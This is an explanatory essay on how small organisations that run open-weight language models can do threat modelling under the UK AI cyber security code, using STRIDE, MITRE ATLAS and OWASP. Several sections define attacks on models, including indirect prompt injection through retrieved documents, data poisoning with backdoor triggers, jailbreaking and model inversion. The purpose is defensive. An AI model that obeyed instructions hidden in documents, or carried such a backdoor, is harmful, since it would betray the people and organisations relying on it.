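# Threat modelling for a small organisation running an open-access language model

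## The organisation, the model and the method

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what should follow the text it has received. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers release open-access models, often called open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. These models are not always open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private or restrict use through the licence.

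Small organisations choose open-access models to save money, to keep their data private, or to adapt a model to a narrow subject by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. An organisation that runs its own model also takes on security work that a commercial supplier would otherwise do. Threat modelling is the usual way to identify that work. It produces a threat model, which is a written account of what the system is, what could go wrong with it, what its owners will do about those problems, and whether those measures worked.

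The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of thirteen principles for organisations that build or run AI systems. The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write a guide showing how they might follow it. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through four scenarios. One of them, "Open-Access LLM", concerns a small organisation and includes three cases.

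### Three small organisations

The first case is a developer that builds a model for legal work and contract negotiation, plans to release it openly, and hopes to earn money from support agreements. The second is a law firm that combines an open-access model with its confidential casework so that its lawyers can find precedents and statutes quickly. The third is a rural development body that both develops and uses a model to give farmers local advice on crops and pests.

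The UK government assigns duties to organisations of any size according to what they do with a model. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a System Operator embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure. An organisation can be both, as the rural body is. The legal-model company is a Developer. The law firm is mainly a System Operator, but if it fine-tunes the model on old case files, it becomes a Developer too, because fine-tuning is a form of adapting. The definition of Developer covers systems as well as models, so a firm that only builds its own search tool around a downloaded model could arguably be one.

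These differences change what each organisation has to protect. The legal-model company has to protect how its weights are trained and released, but not their secrecy, because it will publish them. If someone adds bad material to the training data or replaces the release file, every customer receives a faulty model. If the training data included a client's contract, the model may reproduce parts of it to anyone, and the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

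The law firm needs to protect its case files, the answers it gets, and the questions its lawyers type, which alone can reveal a client's position. It did not help train the model and largely takes the weights on trust. Much of what the rural body holds is already public, such as pest leaflets and planting calendars. The serious harms for it would be a confident answer that gives the wrong pesticide dose, or a service failure in the week the blight arrives. Its interface is probably the most exposed of the three, since its users are members of the public.

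The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* divides responsibilities more finely. It is part of a free guide to AI security that volunteers maintain under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). A customer of a hosted model is still responsible for the security of its application, prompts, retrieved data, user accounts and monitoring. An organisation that runs someone else's model is also responsible for the choice of model, file integrity, isolation, patching and capacity. One that trains or adapts a model is responsible, in addition, for the training data, training process, evaluation and decision to release. The overview recommends recording these duties for each component, because a single product often mixes all three arrangements. For example, a law firm might run its main model in-house but send documents to an outside service for indexing.

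### What self-hosting involves

Suppose the rural body sets up its advice service on its own machine. Someone downloads the weights from a model hub, a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face. They then install an inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. Farmers reach the server only through a user interface, usually a web page. The service also has a document store, which holds the body's leaflets, and logs that accumulate on the disk.

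When a farmer asks about aphids on beans, the interface passes the question to a search step, which finds the closest passages in the document store and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. This process, called retrieval, lets a model answer from documents that were never in its training data. The inference server produces an answer from the combined text, the interface displays it, and the logs keep a copy of the question, the passages and the answer. In a law firm, these logs create a second archive of confidential material, which the people who set permissions on the case files may not have considered.

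By running the model itself, the organisation keeps its data in-house. A model on a provider's servers has to receive its input in readable form, so sensitive text exists unencrypted outside the customer's own systems, as the OWASP AI Exchange points out. The provider may log that text, and a court may order the provider to keep the logs, as happened to OpenAI in the United States. The OWASP AI Exchange rates an open-weight model on the organisation's own premises as the most secure arrangement, with a private cloud close behind if the organisation trusts the cloud company. A paid service that hosts open-weight models is more convenient, but it sends the data outside the organisation.

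An organisation that hosts its own model loses the commercial provider's staff, who patch the servers and watch for abuse across all customers. A flaw in the inference server stays open until someone in the office installs the update, and nobody notices an attacker probing the system at night unless the organisation has arranged monitoring. The same contributors concede that a vendor may protect its environment better than the customer could protect its own, and note that self-hosting rules out the largest models.

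Public weights also create a risk of their own. An attacker who has the same model, or a similar one, can test attacks on it in private, as often as needed, and then use one that already works on the live service. Rate limits and monitoring on the live service do not affect this private testing.

### Threat modelling in four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organised the method around four plain questions. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), a team begins by asking "What are we working on?" and then considers "What can go wrong?" For each problem it finds, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?", and it checks its work at the end with "Did we do a good job?" Shostack worked on the phrasing between 2006 and 2014 and prefers that people not change it. Asking "What are we building?",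 for example, tends to bring in the whole system, including finished parts, while "working on" keeps a team's attention on what it can still change easily. That limit is useful for an organisation with one part-time technician.

Teams often answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. It needs boxes for people and outside systems, circles for running software, parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for moving data. For the rural body, arrows run from the farmer to the web interface, then to the search step, which draws on the leaflet store, and then to the inference server. The answer returns the same way, with a side arrow into the logs. Two more arrows from outside show the weights coming from the model hub and the leaflets coming from seed companies and government agencies. A staff member with the administrator's password connects to everything.

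Dashed lines across the arrows then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. The boundaries between the public and the interface and between the hub and the server are obvious. The one around the leaflet store is easier to miss. The leaflets sit on the body's own disk, but strangers wrote them, and the model receives their text in the same stream as the farmer's question. The OWASP AI Exchange puts a separate trust boundary at every stage of retrieval, from collecting the documents to generating the answer. It adds that the search index rarely keeps the source files' access permissions. That hardly matters for pest leaflets, but in a law firm it could show one team's case to another.

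STRIDE, the best-known aid for answering "What can go wrong?", is a checklist of six kinds of threat, each of which damages one property a system should have. The definitions below follow Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, and the examples apply them to the farm advice service.

| Threat | Meaning | Property lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authenticity | A stranger posts a model on the hub under a name one letter away from a known developer's, and the body downloads it |
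| Tampering | Making unauthorised changes | Integrity | Someone edits a leaflet so that the spray dose is ten times too high |
| Repudiation | Denying an action or responsibility for it | Non-repudiation | A farmer blames the service for a lost crop, and without logs nobody can establish what it advised |
| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone who should not see it | Confidentiality | The log of questions, with names and field locations, is readable from the internet |
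| Denial of service | Using up resources that the service needs | Availability | A script sends thousands of very long questions, and real ones time out |
| Elevation of privilege | Letting someone do what they have no authority to do | Authorisation | A visitor without an account reaches the server's management page and replaces the model |

The team checks each arrow and store in the diagram against the six STRIDE categories, taking most care where an arrow crosses a dashed line. STRIDE is older than language models and fits them imperfectly. A leaflet with hidden instructions for the model is a kind of tampering, but the resulting damage may be disclosure or elevation of privilege. If the model gets a dose wrong with no attacker involved, the error fits none of the six categories. Shostack deliberately kept his question wider than the checklist, partly so that people who know nothing about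 STRIDE can answer it, such as an agronomist, who would probably think of the wrong dose first.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in four ways. It can mitigate a threat by adding a control, a measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful. It can eliminate the threat by dropping the feature that creates it, such as photo uploads that the organisation doesn't really need. It can transfer the threat to someone better placed to handle it, through a contract or insurance, or it can accept it. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called residual risk, and the UK government warns that it will stay comparatively high for AI systems. In Shostack's view, the repairs are separate work. The threat model is finished for now when the team has a list of tasks and a note of what it has chosen not to do and why.

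The question "Did we do a good job?" includes mechanical checks of whether the diagram matches the actual system, whether every threat got a response, and whether there is a test for it. Shostack also wants people to say whether they would do the exercise again. Some of his colleagues changed the wording to "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, for the sake of organisations that are just starting. He sees the appeal but thinks the change draws attention away from improvement over the years.

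### Threats and risks

Threat modelling is easily confused with risk assessment. A threat model records what could happen and how. A risk assessment estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, to decide which to address first. For example, a threat model might record that someone could replace the language model through the management page. The risk assessment might then rate this threat as serious but unlikely, because the page can only be reached from inside the office.

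Practitioners differ on how much risk assessment belongs in threat modelling. Shostack + Associates leave likelihood and impact to risk management, and accept that a team may choose its responses by informal agreement because that is quicker. Sotiropoulos wants the threat model to record the likelihood and severity of each threat. The OWASP AI Exchange takes a position between these two, including an initial look at impact so that a team can discard threats that do not matter to it, and leaving more detailed rating for later. In one of its examples, a system's owners worry only about leaks. If the system cannot send data to an outsider, hidden instructions in a document remain a theoretical threat and need no treatment.

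It makes some sense for a small organisation to list threats first and rate them later. It has few incidents of its own to estimate probabilities from, and a threat that somebody dismisses as unlikely before writing it down tends not to come up again.

### Four attacks on models

Some attacks exploit the way a model learns or reads, and they need definitions of their own.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it in (direct injection) or hide it in a document, email or web page that the model later receives as input (indirect injection).

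Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from a model's outputs by sending repeated queries and adjusting each one based on the last answer.

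Membership inference determines whether a particular person or record was in the training data. The attacker enters that person's details and studies the output. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that this does harm only when membership is itself secret, as with a model trained on the histories of convicted criminals.

The UK government names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as attacks that a threat model should address. The last two are a concern for organisations that train a model on private data. A law firm that retrieves its case files but never fine-tunes a model on them has none of its own data in the weights for an attacker to extract. Its files can still leak through the document store, the model's answers or the logs.

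### The threat catalogues

Nobody has to think up such attacks from nothing. Three public catalogues list them, and they differ a good deal in purpose.

MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a knowledge base of what attackers do to AI systems. It is arranged as a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at a given stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it. *MITRE ATLAS*, a CyberDefenders glossary entry that describes the release of 27 May 2026, states that every technique rests on published research or a documented incident. The training company EC-Council counts 16 tactics and 170 techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. These totals date quickly because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They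 also describe a new filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which should help a team that is short of time. They thank JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Siemens and Verizon, among other companies, for contributions, so a twelve-person office should expect to find techniques aimed at systems it does not have.

The OWASP AI Exchange is a copyright-free handbook of more than 300 pages that pairs each threat with controls. It covers every kind of AI, from fraud detectors to chatbots. Its most useful part for a small team is a decision tree, with questions about who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system inserts documents into the model's input, and whether that input is sensitive. The answers determine which threats apply, so the legal-model company and the law firm would end up with quite different lists. The Exchange deals only with threats to AI-specific assets such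 as models, prompts and training data. Its contributors refer readers to other sources for problems such as a stolen laptop or a weak password.

The shortest of the three, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out on 3 August 2026. It ranks ten kinds of risk to applications built on language models and gives attack scenarios and mitigations for them. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the ranking. Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency, where a model has more tools or permissions than its task requires, is third. Next come supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption, where uncapped use lets cost or load grow out of control. Misinformation is seventh, and hidden context exposure, the leaking of instructions and other text users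 were not meant to see, is eighth. The last two are vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the index used for retrieval, and improper output handling, where an application passes the model's text unchecked to a browser or another program.

An attack can rank high on that list without being common. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its experts' judgement with thousands of recorded incidents, and the two did not always match. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean cases reach a public database.

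For the small organisation in his scenario, Sotiropoulos suggests a lightweight threat model that uses either ATLAS or the AI Exchange as its library of threats and controls, and he includes the Top 10 in the reading for staff training. His links lead to the 2025 edition of the Top 10. The 2026 edition has the same ten categories, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight have changed rank and "system prompt leakage" has been renamed "hidden context exposure". Excessive agency has moved from sixth to third, and supply chain risk from third to fourth. A threat model that cites these risks by number should therefore give the year.

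## The case for modelling the same threats as a large provider

For provision 3.1 of the UK code, Sotiropoulos has the small organisation carry out the same type of threat modelling as the technology company in his "LLM Platform" scenario, which builds a large model for text, audio and images and sells access to it. He doesn't explain why the two should be treated alike, but there is a good reason to do so.

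Attacks on a language model depend on how the model works, which does not change with the size of its owner. A hidden instruction in a pest leaflet can mislead the rural body's model just as one in an email can mislead a bank's. A model that has learned from private records may repeat them, regardless of who trained it. Accordingly, the UK government sets no threshold for staff or turnover in its definitions of Developer and System Operator.

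Publishing the weights strengthens the argument. A commercial provider that finds a flaw can correct the model on its own servers for every customer, but the legal-model company can only release a new version and hope that people install it. The UK government warns that Developers will probably discover poisoned training data after training, if at all, and by then any number of firms could be running the model. Those firms also rely on the company's threat model when they write their own. Under provision 3.2, Developers must tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that the operators can plan for them, but the company cannot warn them about a threat it never considered. A small publisher may therefore have more reason than a large host to be thorough before release.

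The argument is weaker for the law firm and the rural body, because their mistakes can seriously harm their own clients and users but do not spread to other organisations. Using the same list of threats as a large provider also does not require equal work on each one. A small team can consider a threat and write a sentence on why it does not apply.

### The documents and their status

The UK government published the code and Sotiropoulos's guide together on 31 January 2025. In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the government expects anyone who chooses to follow the code to meet at least the requirements. The guide's examples are less binding, because Sotiropoulos accepts that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. A small firm that models fewer threats than the platform could therefore still comply.

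The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the international version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, as a technical specification (TS 104 223) in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard (EN 304 223) on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it from 31 December 2025 and lists no directive or regulation connected with it. Principle 3, on threats and risks, is almost word for word the same in the UK code and the European Standard.

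When the technical specification came out, ETSI promised a practical guide for small and medium enterprises, with case studies. Its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as TR 104 128, followed in May. The guide's intended readers include small firms, charities and local authorities, and it gives examples for each provision, as Sotiropoulos's text does. The UK government had planned to submit his text to ETSI as material for such a guide. The European Standard refers to TR 104 128 for examples, so an organisation that wants to follow the standard should read both texts.

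ETSI is preparing a specification, TS 104 216, for checking whether a system conforms to the standard. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a reference page for software architects, lists a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, as forthcoming. In January 2026 the public-sector news site wired-gov reported that the UK would soon update its code to match the European Standard.

### Principle 3 for a small organisation

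Provision 3.1 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage risks. It recommends, but does not require, regular reviews and coverage of AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" according to risk, from continuous checks on dangerous systems to annual checks on safer ones.

Copying the LLM Platform's entry involves more than it first appears to, because that entry builds on the one for a fraud-detection company. Together, the two entries cover the running service and the environment where the team trains the model. The threats during development are poisoning, tampering with the model, and serialisation attacks, which hide malicious code in a model file. Once the system is running, the threats include evasion (inputs designed to produce a wrong result), model extraction (copying a model by querying it), and model inversion and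 other attempts to infer private data. The platform's entry adds jailbreaking (using prompts to get past a model's safety rules) and overreliance (people trusting its answers too much). The platform also has to consider the ethical, social and regulatory consequences.

A small organisation can quickly rule out some threats on this list. Nobody needs to extract a model that anyone can download, and a law firm that does no fine-tuning has no training data of its own to poison. Other threats matter more than they would to a technology company. Overreliance is probably the most serious for the rural body, since a farmer may act on a wrong pesticide dose. Record-keeping is the larger burden, because Sotiropoulos wants the team to rate each threat, describe it in detail and list a matching control from OWASP or MITRE.

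Under provision 3.1.1, the team must repeat its threat modelling whenever it adds or changes a setting. One example is a decision to allow community contributions or plugins, add-ons that give a model new functions and could bring in malicious code. If the rural body added a plugin for weather forecasts, it would add an arrow to its existing diagram and ask what a false or malicious forecast could do, which would not take long. But read literally, the provision also covers trivial settings, such as maximum answer length. A small team would do better to write down in advance which changes call for a review, such as any change to what the model can read or do.

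Provision 3.1.2 requires Developers to manage the risk from functions that a system does not need. This is one of the easiest measures for a service that the organisation runs itself. The rural body can leave image input switched off, which gives attackers one less way in. The measure is much harder in the example for the small organisation, where Sotiropoulos wants the legal-model company to disable general-purpose use and explain the restriction to users. A language model has no separate legal component that the company could keep while removing the rest. The company would have to train the model to refuse other requests or put a filter around it, and people who download the weights may be able to undo either.

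Provision 3.1.3 requires System Operators to consider expense and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. This gives a small organisation most of its flexibility, because it can openly accept a risk when the control would cost too much. However, the provision does not mention Developers, and Principle 3 has no equivalent for the legal-model company.

For ratings, Sotiropoulos again refers the small organisation to the LLM Platform, which rates the known risks of general-purpose models, including copyright claims, as high. His example of a company chatbot would be a better guide. In that example, hidden instructions in documents are a high risk if the chatbot helps with recruitment and a low one if it summarises internal papers. Similarly, the law firm could rate this threat as high when the model reads documents from the other side in a dispute, and low when it reads only the firm's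 own standard contracts.

Provision 3.3 recommends that System Operators get assurance from any outside party responsible for part of their security. Sotiropoulos reduces this to a simple self-assessment checklist for suppliers, covering data privacy, model integrity and security standards, and advises against complex outside integrations. A local hosting company might well complete the checklist, but the developer of a popular free model, which has no contract with the law firm, probably won't. Under provision 2.7, he suggests a more realistic fallback for service providers, reading the provider's published documentation and recording the findings on a wiki page.

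Provision 3.4 recommends continuous monitoring and contains the government's warning about high residual risk, so a threat model that ends with a list of accepted risks can be complete. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), officials changed the provision from "should" to "shall" after a public consultation, but both the code and the European Standard have "should". Either way, Sotiropoulos's example for the small organisation is demanding, because the team reads a research paper about a new way to jailbreak models and then develops extra safety features in response.

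### What the guide reduces for small organisations

Sotiropoulos does make allowances for an organisation's size, and the main ones are below. They mention red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Provision | Larger organisation | Small organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Assesses risk within a formal framework, with governance reviews | Describes on a wiki page how it assesses risk |
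| 3.1.2 | Requires governance approval of the threat model before deployment | Uses standard, reusable templates in free diagram tools |
| 4.1 | Regularly tests how well staff judge the model's output | Treats such tests as "nice to have" |
| 7.1 | Adopts a supply-chain security framework | Consults the standards and official guidance |
| 9.1 | Runs penetration tests or red-team exercises, some with specialists from several fields | Does light red teaming itself and invites experts from the open-source community |
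| 9.2.1 | Hires outside security testers | Recruits volunteers, and hires experts if it can afford them |

Nearly all of these allowances concern committees, formal procedures and paid help, and they leave the list of threats and much of the technical work unchanged. In his examples, the small organisation still keeps an inventory of its models, datasets and software, logs changes to them, and separates development from the live service. It restricts access by role and requires a second login factor. It also publishes a policy for reporting vulnerabilities that promises a response within 48 hours. The guide therefore largely follows the idea that a small organisation faces the same threats as a large one and has to deal with them more cheaply.

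Community red teaming is the least convincing substitute. Volunteers have an obvious reason to test a model that thousands of people use, but much less reason to test a pest-control adviser for one district. The law firm could not invite strangers to attack a system that holds its case files, but it could build a copy with invented files for them to attack. The legal-model company is the most likely to attract volunteers, because it publishes its model and its customers would benefit from the results.

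### Inconsistencies in the guide

Under provision 2.2, Sotiropoulos suggests a lightweight threat model for the small organisation. Under provision 3.1, he asks for the platform's type of modelling and does not mention making it lighter. He probably meant "type" to refer to the range of threats and "lightweight" to the time spent on each, which would make the two provisions consistent. A small organisation could still reasonably ask whether a two-page table is enough, and he does not answer that.

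The small organisation's lighter version also omits MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, which the platform uses together with ATLAS under 2.2. If the team chooses the AI Exchange, whose contributors refer readers elsewhere for conventional threats, its threat model could cover model inversion carefully but leave out stolen passwords. Yet under 3.1, Sotiropoulos asks for both kinds of threat.

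His advice on APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a system, is harder to reconcile. Under provision 6.2, he marks rate limits and an API gateway, which controls and records incoming requests, as "not applicable" to the small organisation. Under 4.2, the same organisation offers an API that answers legal questions with references to principles and past cases. He may have in mind an interface that customers run on their own machines, in which case they would have to set the limits, and under 6.2 he does suggest giving customers guidelines on monitoring. But if the organisation hosts the API itself, it must have controls, because provision 6.2 of the code requires them from any Developer that offers an API to outside customers. A basic rate limit is usually a small change to the web server's settings, and the rural body should have one on its public page even if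 that page is not considered an API.

Much of the trouble comes from combining three different organisations in one scenario. Most of the examples suit the company that publishes a legal model. Under 3.1.2, the small organisation restricts its model to legal work, and under 10.2.1 it warns users that the model does badly on finance. Neither measure would help the body advising farmers much. Under 2.1, Sotiropoulos offers two choices: fine-tuning an existing model, which may mean sharing sensitive data with its provider, or building one from scratch. He leaves out the option of downloading an open-access model's weights and fine-tuning them on the organisation's own machine.

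Monitoring a model's internal states is difficult to fit into any lightweight approach. In its counterpart to provision 12.3, ETSI recommends that Developers and System Operators monitor their systems' internal states where this could help them deal with threats. In a language model, those states include attention weights, the numbers that control how much each piece of text affects the processing of the others. An organisation that runs its own model can record them, which a customer of a hosted model usually cannot, but recognising an attack in them is specialist research. Because the recommendation applies only where monitoring would help, a small team can note that it lacks the expertise and leave this monitoring out.

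### What a team of five could manage

If one of the five has solid technical skills and can spend part of the week on security, the team could meet most of Principle 3. It could draw the diagram, go through one catalogue, rate the threats, and record which ones it accepts and why. It could also switch off unused functions, send suppliers a checklist, and review the threat model when the system's permissions or data sources change. Several of the code's other demands are also modest. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets people check that a file has not changed, takes a single command. A vulnerability policy can be one web page with a contact address.

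Recurring duties are harder than one-off tasks, especially when the technical person is ill or on holiday. Someone has to install patches, read security news, and test each major release. The 48-hour response time is Sotiropoulos's figure and does not appear in the code, so the team could instead promise a response within five working days and keep to it. For testing, he lists free tools such as Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The team would still need to write test questions for its own subject, and an agronomist could do much of that for the rural body.

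The team probably could not develop new safety training every time a researcher published a jailbreak, interpret attention weights for monitoring, or count on finding independent testers who understand language models. The code and the European Standard recommend the monitoring and the independent testing but do not require them, and the safety training is only Sotiropoulos's example of how to follow another recommendation. A team of five could therefore do none of the three and still meet the underlying requirements.

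Provision 2.2 is too strong for an organisation of any size. It states that Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand attacks designed for AI. The warning about remaining risk in provision 3.4 implies that nobody can fully ensure this. A small organisation would be more honest if it recorded which attacks it tested and which succeeded.

### Cost and skills in the government's consultation

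The UK government consulted on a draft of the code between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses. Of the 106 people and organisations that answered the question about Principle 3, which covers threat modelling, 84% supported including it and 9% opposed it. The answers about cost are more useful here, because it is easier to support a principle than to pay for putting it into practice.

Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about the requirements' financial and other effects, 62% expected to be affected, 15% did not, and 23% did not know. Thirty-five of those expecting an effect gave details. They most often mentioned cost, and many also raised their capacity and capability to do the work. Fewer feared they would struggle to find people with the right skills. Very few gave figures. The UK government did not break these answers down by size of organisation, so it is unclear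 whether small firms expected a heavier burden than large ones.

When asked about alternatives to a voluntary code, a few respondents agreed with the government that regulation would be burdensome, particularly for smaller companies. Others wanted the government to make the security requirements compulsory. When asked about further policies, many respondents called for investment in skills.

The government responded by commissioning the guide, especially for small and medium enterprises, and by studying the market for AI security services. It found a significant number of services that match parts of the code, which helps organisations that can afford them. The consultation took place before the guide existed, so we cannot tell from it whether Sotiropoulos's allowances for small organisations solved the problem.

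The government argued that the damage from a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security, but gave no figures for either. For a team of five, whether this is true depends on how likely an attack is and how much of the risk a few cheap measures would remove.

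## The case for a short threat model and ordinary security first

Many security practitioners would have a small organisation start with passwords, updates and backups, and write only a page or two about the language model. This is more a common practice than a stated rule, and the texts that support it do not set a page limit.

The first argument for a short threat model is that a small office faces far more threats than its staff can attend to. While the rural body's technician rates the risk of model extraction, an overdue update stays uninstalled, and a threat catalogue that the team abandons halfway through protects nothing. Ordinary weaknesses also give an attacker most of what an attack on the model would. Someone who steals the administrator's password can read the farmers' questions, rewrite the leaflets and replace the model without knowing any machine learning.

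The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by Shostack and fourteen others, supports part of this argument, that a team can start small and come back later. It values "doing threat modeling over talking about it" and puts finding and fixing design problems above "checkbox compliance". It recommends taking on a manageable part of the system at a time and warns against "admiration for the problem", meaning analysis that never reaches a remedy. But it also calls for thoroughness, varied viewpoints and continuous refinement, so it doesn't support writing one page and stopping.

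### How much small organisations can do

The best UK evidence on capacity is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Home Office and the government's science and technology department (DSIT). The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Micro businesses have fewer than ten staff and small ones have 10 to 49, so a twelve-person law firm counts as small.

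| In the past year, or at the time of the survey | Micro businesses | Small businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 28% |
| Gave staff security training | 14% | 33% | 17% |
| Had a formal policy on cyber risks | 31% | 52% | 33% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 25% |
| Reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 9% |

The people responsible for security are rarely specialists. In micro businesses, the person who answered the survey was most often the chief executive (22%), and only 3% held an IT job. In small businesses, it was most often an office manager (26%). Only 27% of charities and 41% of small businesses had done a risk assessment that covered cyber security, and the figure for small businesses was down from 48% a year earlier. For the rest, a threat model with a rating and a matching control for every entry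 would be a lot to start with. AI has made little difference to security practices so far. Of the businesses that use AI or are considering it, 24% have security practices for it.

The incidents in the survey also support putting ordinary security first. Phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or payment, reached 38% of all businesses, and about half of those that noticed any attack noticed only phishing. The typical business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and for micro and small businesses the most expensive 5% of cases cost at least £4,000. These figures cover only what small organisations noticed, which may be much less than what happened. Nearly half of the businesses considered AI irrelevant to them, so the survey cannot measure how often attackers target self-hosted models.

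Smaller studies suggest why so few owners model threats. For the master's dissertation *Development of a threat modelling framework and a web-based threat modelling tool*, Getir (2024) contacted 320 owners and managers of micro businesses, mostly in Europe, and received 19 usable replies. None of the 19 had ever modelled the threats to their business. They most often blamed a lack of knowledge or time, and four thought cyber threats did not apply to them.

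Getir then built a web tool for people with no technical background. It takes the owner through six layers, starting with the owner's habits and moving outwards to employees, assets, network, customers and surroundings. Most questions are yes-or-no, and the tool returns a risk score, some recommendations and a data-flow diagram. All five people who tried it learned of threats they had not known about and found it fairly or very easy to use.

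Five volunteers are too few to prove much, and Getir recorded their opinions without checking whether their security improved. The more useful finding may be that two of the five found some terms unfamiliar, including "MFA" (multi-factor authentication) and "threat modelling" itself. An owner who does not know what MFA is will struggle to use MITRE ATLAS.

### What the baseline schemes cover

A baseline scheme is a short list of measures that any organisation should have. Cyber Essentials, which the UK government backs, requires basic technical controls in five areas. Each area covers part of the security of a self-hosted model but leaves gaps.

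| Cyber Essentials area | What it does for a self-hosted model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and internet gateways | Keeps the inference server's management page off the internet | Harmful text in a question that users are allowed to send |
| Secure configuration | Removes default passwords and unused services | Instructions hidden in a document that the model reads |
| User access control | Limits who can change the model or open the logs | A search index that ignores the permissions on the original files |
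| Malware protection | May catch known malicious code in a downloaded file | A backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers |
| Patch management | Closes known flaws in the inference server | Bad behaviour that the model learned in training |

In the survey, 24% of businesses and 13% of charities had controls in all five areas, and 12% of small businesses held the certificate. Certification has some commercial value. One firm told the interviewers that clients were asking for it, and a charity said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it. An organisation unsure where to start can use the free Cyber Essentials Readiness Tool, a questionnaire that produces an action plan. Getir points out that it does not cover customers or physical security, which the rural body would have to consider separately.

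The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, has a longer list. Version 8.1 (2024) of its Critical Security Controls has 56 measures in Implementation Group 1, the part for organisations with little security expertise. They include an inventory of equipment and software, backups, log collection, staff training and a named person to handle incidents. Backups would let the rural body restore its leaflets after someone tampered with them, provided that somebody noticed. But like Cyber Essentials, Implementation Group 1 has no measure for a document that carries instructions or a model with hidden behaviour, and this is the main objection to relying on ordinary security.

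Threat modelling methods designed for AI can miss many of the relevant risks. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three of these methods to a smaller firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Nine of the OWASP Top 10 categories were relevant to the system, and no method covered more than four. One missed prompt injection, and all three missed supply chain risks, excessive agency and misinformation.

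Seven of the firm's developers read a report on the results. They asked for checklists, a short training session and a link to their existing task-tracking software. These requests fit the case for a short threat model, since the elaborate methods were incomplete anyway. But the developers also valued the warnings about prompt injection and data poisoning, and one admitted that the team would not have spotted data leaks through cloud services on its own. So they needed some questions about AI, though probably not a whole method.

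### Drafting a threat model with a language model

A language model can now write the first draft of a threat model, which makes threat modelling much less work. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes the usual steps. The team supplies a data-flow diagram and a written description of the system. The software retrieves relevant passages from threat catalogues and earlier threat models and adds them to the prompt. The language model then lists threats to each part of the system and suggests mitigations. An automatic check tests the draft for errors and scores it, and the team decides whether to refine the prompt and try again.

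A small organisation can manage with less. In *AI-assisted threat modelling*, Brabban (2025), a consultant at Equal Experts, uses written instructions to make an ordinary chatbot act as a coach that asks questions about the system and records the answers. He gets a first draft in a couple of hours. The instructions make the chatbot stop before it ranks the risks or assigns tasks, because he wants people to make those decisions. He also warns against pasting confidential information into a public chatbot, and finds that a general description of the system is enough.

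The law firm could avoid that problem by using its own local model, though the results would be somewhat worse. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight models sort threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling.

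Other tests measure how many threats a draft misses. Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, gave six models 100 designs for systems in Amazon's cloud and compared their output with threat models by security engineers. At its best, GPT-4.1 matched 98.7% of the engineers' STRIDE entries but only 49.9% of their MITRE ATT&CK entries. STRIDE has six categories and ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, which probably explains much of the difference. Extra help did not always improve results. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, saw its STRIDE score fall from 57.6% to 19.6% when it was given three worked examples along with the system diagram.

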